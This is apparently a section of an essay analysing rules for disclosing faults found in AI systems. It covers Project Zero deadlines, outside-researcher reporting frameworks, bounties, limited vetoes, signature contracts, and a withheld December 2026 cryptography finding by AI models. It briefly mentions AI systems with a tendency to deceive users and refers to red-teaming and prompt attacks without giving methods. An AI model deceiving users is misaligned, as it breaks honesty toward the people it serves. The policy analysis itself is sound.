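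AI has since made the old timetable too slow. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with language models find flaws faster and can work out a flaw's details almost as soon as a company releases the fix. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Until November 2026, Project Zero waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details. Under its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes on day 90 regardless of when the fix arrives. It plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A company that wants its customers to have time to install a fix must therefore finish it early.

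A deadline delays the finder's credit but does not let the developer cancel it. In the red-teaming example, searching was worth 0.20 to the researcher under the unilateral rule and 0.025 under the developer's veto. If there is again a 10% chance each month that somebody else publishes the same result first and takes all the credit, searching is worth about 0.15 with a 90-day deadline and 0.18 with a 30-day one. The chance of rediscovery is also a reason to hurry for the public's sake, because the other discoverer may be an attacker.

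An early notice can protect the finder's claim to a discovery while the details are withheld. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week of reporting each flaw which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. The notice contains no technical details (Willis, 2025). Its purpose was to warn other companies that depend on the same software, but a dated notice also lets a finder show who reported the flaw first.

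An AI company could give its own researchers the same right, with the deadline counted from when they tell the developer about a fault. This rule would suit faults that the developer can fix quickly, such as a gap in a filter. A tendency to deceive users may take a new round of training to remove, so the deadline might pass before the fault is fixed. Publication would then embarrass the developer and warn users, but not necessarily help attackers.

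### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders who find faults in AI systems often have no agreed procedure for reporting them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they tend either to email the developer, who may never act, or to post the fault on social media. Emailing leaves everything to the developer, while posting is unilateral release with no warning.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes in 2025. Researchers would use a standard report and follow rules of good conduct, such as protecting users' privacy. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed the rules. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every developer whose system had a similar fault and keep a public record of how each responded.

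Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a reporting tool and surveyed 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and only three let reporters stay anonymous. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when competitors' systems probably have the same fault.

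Longpre and colleagues' tool sends one report to as many developers, security agencies and public databases as the finder chooses. The finder can also download the report and send it directly. Finders therefore have a unilateral right to disclose and can choose who sees the report, which is more than most employees have. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads people to report more faults.

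A promise not to sue encourages researchers to look for problems by lowering the penalty for publishing. In the earlier example, cutting that penalty from 0.5 to 0 raised the value of searching from 0.12 to 0.20. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, has drafted a legal safe harbour of this kind for AI research. Anonymity also protects researchers, but it denies them credit for their findings.

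Money can partly replace credit. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) cites studies showing that companies receive more reports of security flaws when they pay for them. Suppose a bounty for a good finding is worth half as much to the researcher as full public credit. Since searching raises the chance of a good finding by 0.2, the bounty adds 0.10 to the value of searching, even if the developer keeps the finding secret. A company could use bounties to encourage searches for hazards that nobody should publish, provided the bounties cover those hazards. Google's bounty scheme for AI products, for example, covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines.

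### Limited vetoes and independent reviewers

A company could also keep the veto but restrict it to hazards it has listed in advance. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes a body with this kind of limited veto over research. In one example, the body could block work that applies directly to autonomous weapons if there were also specific evidence of military interest, but it could not block work on autonomous systems in general. The proposal warns against giving the veto to one person, who may be biased or may put the institution's interests first.

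Alternatively, the developer could object on any grounds, and an independent reviewer could overrule the objection. The theory describes both arrangements with the same parameter, the chance that a finding is released when the researcher and the developer disagree. The next table applies the red-teaming example to different values of that chance.

| Chance that a disputed finding comes out | Researcher's incentive to search |
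|---|---|
| 0 (consensus rule) | 0.025 |
| 25% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.19 |
| 100% (unilateral rule) | 0.20 |

The researcher keeps almost all of the incentive to search if the list of hazards covers one in ten disputed findings, but the incentive falls to 0.12 if lawyers broaden the list to cover half. A reviewer who sides with the developer half the time has the same effect, so it matters who appoints the reviewer.

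Project Zero has kept its own exception narrow. It may delay publication if that would help prevent harm to users on a very large scale, and it records every exception publicly. It has made five exceptions in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that stayed secret for 216 days. A public count lets outsiders notice if a company starts to call everything hazardous.

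A reviewer who can only settle disputes cannot stop a hazardous finding that both the researcher and the developer want to publish, so the reviewer also needs the power to block publication. The table assumes that hazardous findings are no more impressive than others, but the most dangerous flaws may be the ones that would earn a researcher the most admiration. A researcher who specialises in such flaws would expect the hazard rule to block far more than a tenth of their work.

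### Speaking only if others do

Some researchers stay silent because they fear being the only one to speak. Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, suggests collecting signatures in private and publishing them together only if enough people sign. If too few do, nobody learns who signed.

In Cashman's example, one employee has already signed a public letter and four others support it. For those four, signing is worthwhile only if the letter will have at least two, three, five and five names respectively, including their own. The first two sign in turn, which brings the total to three. The last two do not sign, because either of them alone would bring it only to four. A private contract can hold both of their signatures and release them together, which brings the total to five and protects everyone.

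This is a threshold rule like those in Onuchic and Ramos's simulations, except that the number of signers stays secret unless it reaches the threshold. It could also reduce the unilateralist's curse, as a majority vote does, if each signer independently checks whether the finding is safe to release.

The benefit of a contract over open signing may be small. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) calculates how favourable conditions must be before people join. In the paper's example, the cut-off is 0.618 under a contract and 0.643 under open signing. The contract works only if some people are already committed, the threshold is within reach and the signers trust whoever holds the list. A leak would expose the signers while they were still a small group, which is what they wanted to avoid, and an infiltrator could sign and then recant.

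Having co-signers reduces what a researcher loses by publishing a finding. If it halves that loss from 0.5 to 0.25, the value of searching rises from 0.12 to 0.16. But outsiders may not know which signer made the discovery, so the letter should name the finder if the finder is to get full credit. The contract provides for publishing a statement and a list of names. If the logs behind the statement are confidential, releasing them would still break every signer's employment contract.

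### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Under the last kind of rule, a regulator or another trusted group gets the details of a finding, and the public gets less or nothing. Reporting laws already require this for some incidents. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that followed this pattern for a finding far more hazardous than an embarrassing log.

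While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public learned that the weaknesses exist, are not an immediate threat and are not shared by the newer post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

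The finding concerns cryptography rather than a fault in an AI system, though it also shows that the models have a dangerous ability. It is a useful case because the reason for secrecy is the danger to the public, not a company's wish to hide its own fault. The two companies and the government conferred before anyone published, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. It is unclear from the statement whether the government could have vetoed publication or only advised on it.

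The companies published too little for outsiders to check the finding, so the statement is not verifiable evidence in the theory's sense. Their actions are still informative. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and it would be expensive to do that just to support a false claim.

Partial disclosure also did harm. The government alluded to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies explained them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

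The companies get public credit for the discovery, but the researchers get very little because the statement doesn't name them. It also gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell which company was first. Leaving out names and dates removes one motive for racing to publish, and also part of the reward for searching. Suppose a researcher's employer and a few officials account for 30% of what reputation is worth to that researcher. If only they learn of a finding, searching is worth 0.06 instead of 0.20. The rest of the motive must come from pay, instructions or concern for the public.

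Telling more people would spread the credit further but make a leak more likely. If 20 organisations receive the details and each has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties because sharing risks leaks and has slowed repairs.

Researchers can receive more credit without publishing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post about earlier discoveries, explains that a complete attack on a signature scheme is easy to verify, because anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys and signs real messages. A researcher could prove that such an attack works without sharing the code by signing messages that outsiders choose, although this would reveal which scheme was broken. Attacks that only make a cipher faster to break are harder to verify, and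 experts may need to examine the proof. A small panel could do this in confidence and then name the researchers.

The companies could also set a date for publishing the methods, as Project Zero does, but have not announced one. Secrecy may not last long anyway, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months. Researchers at Anthropic know that such work can earn public credit when the danger is lower. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.
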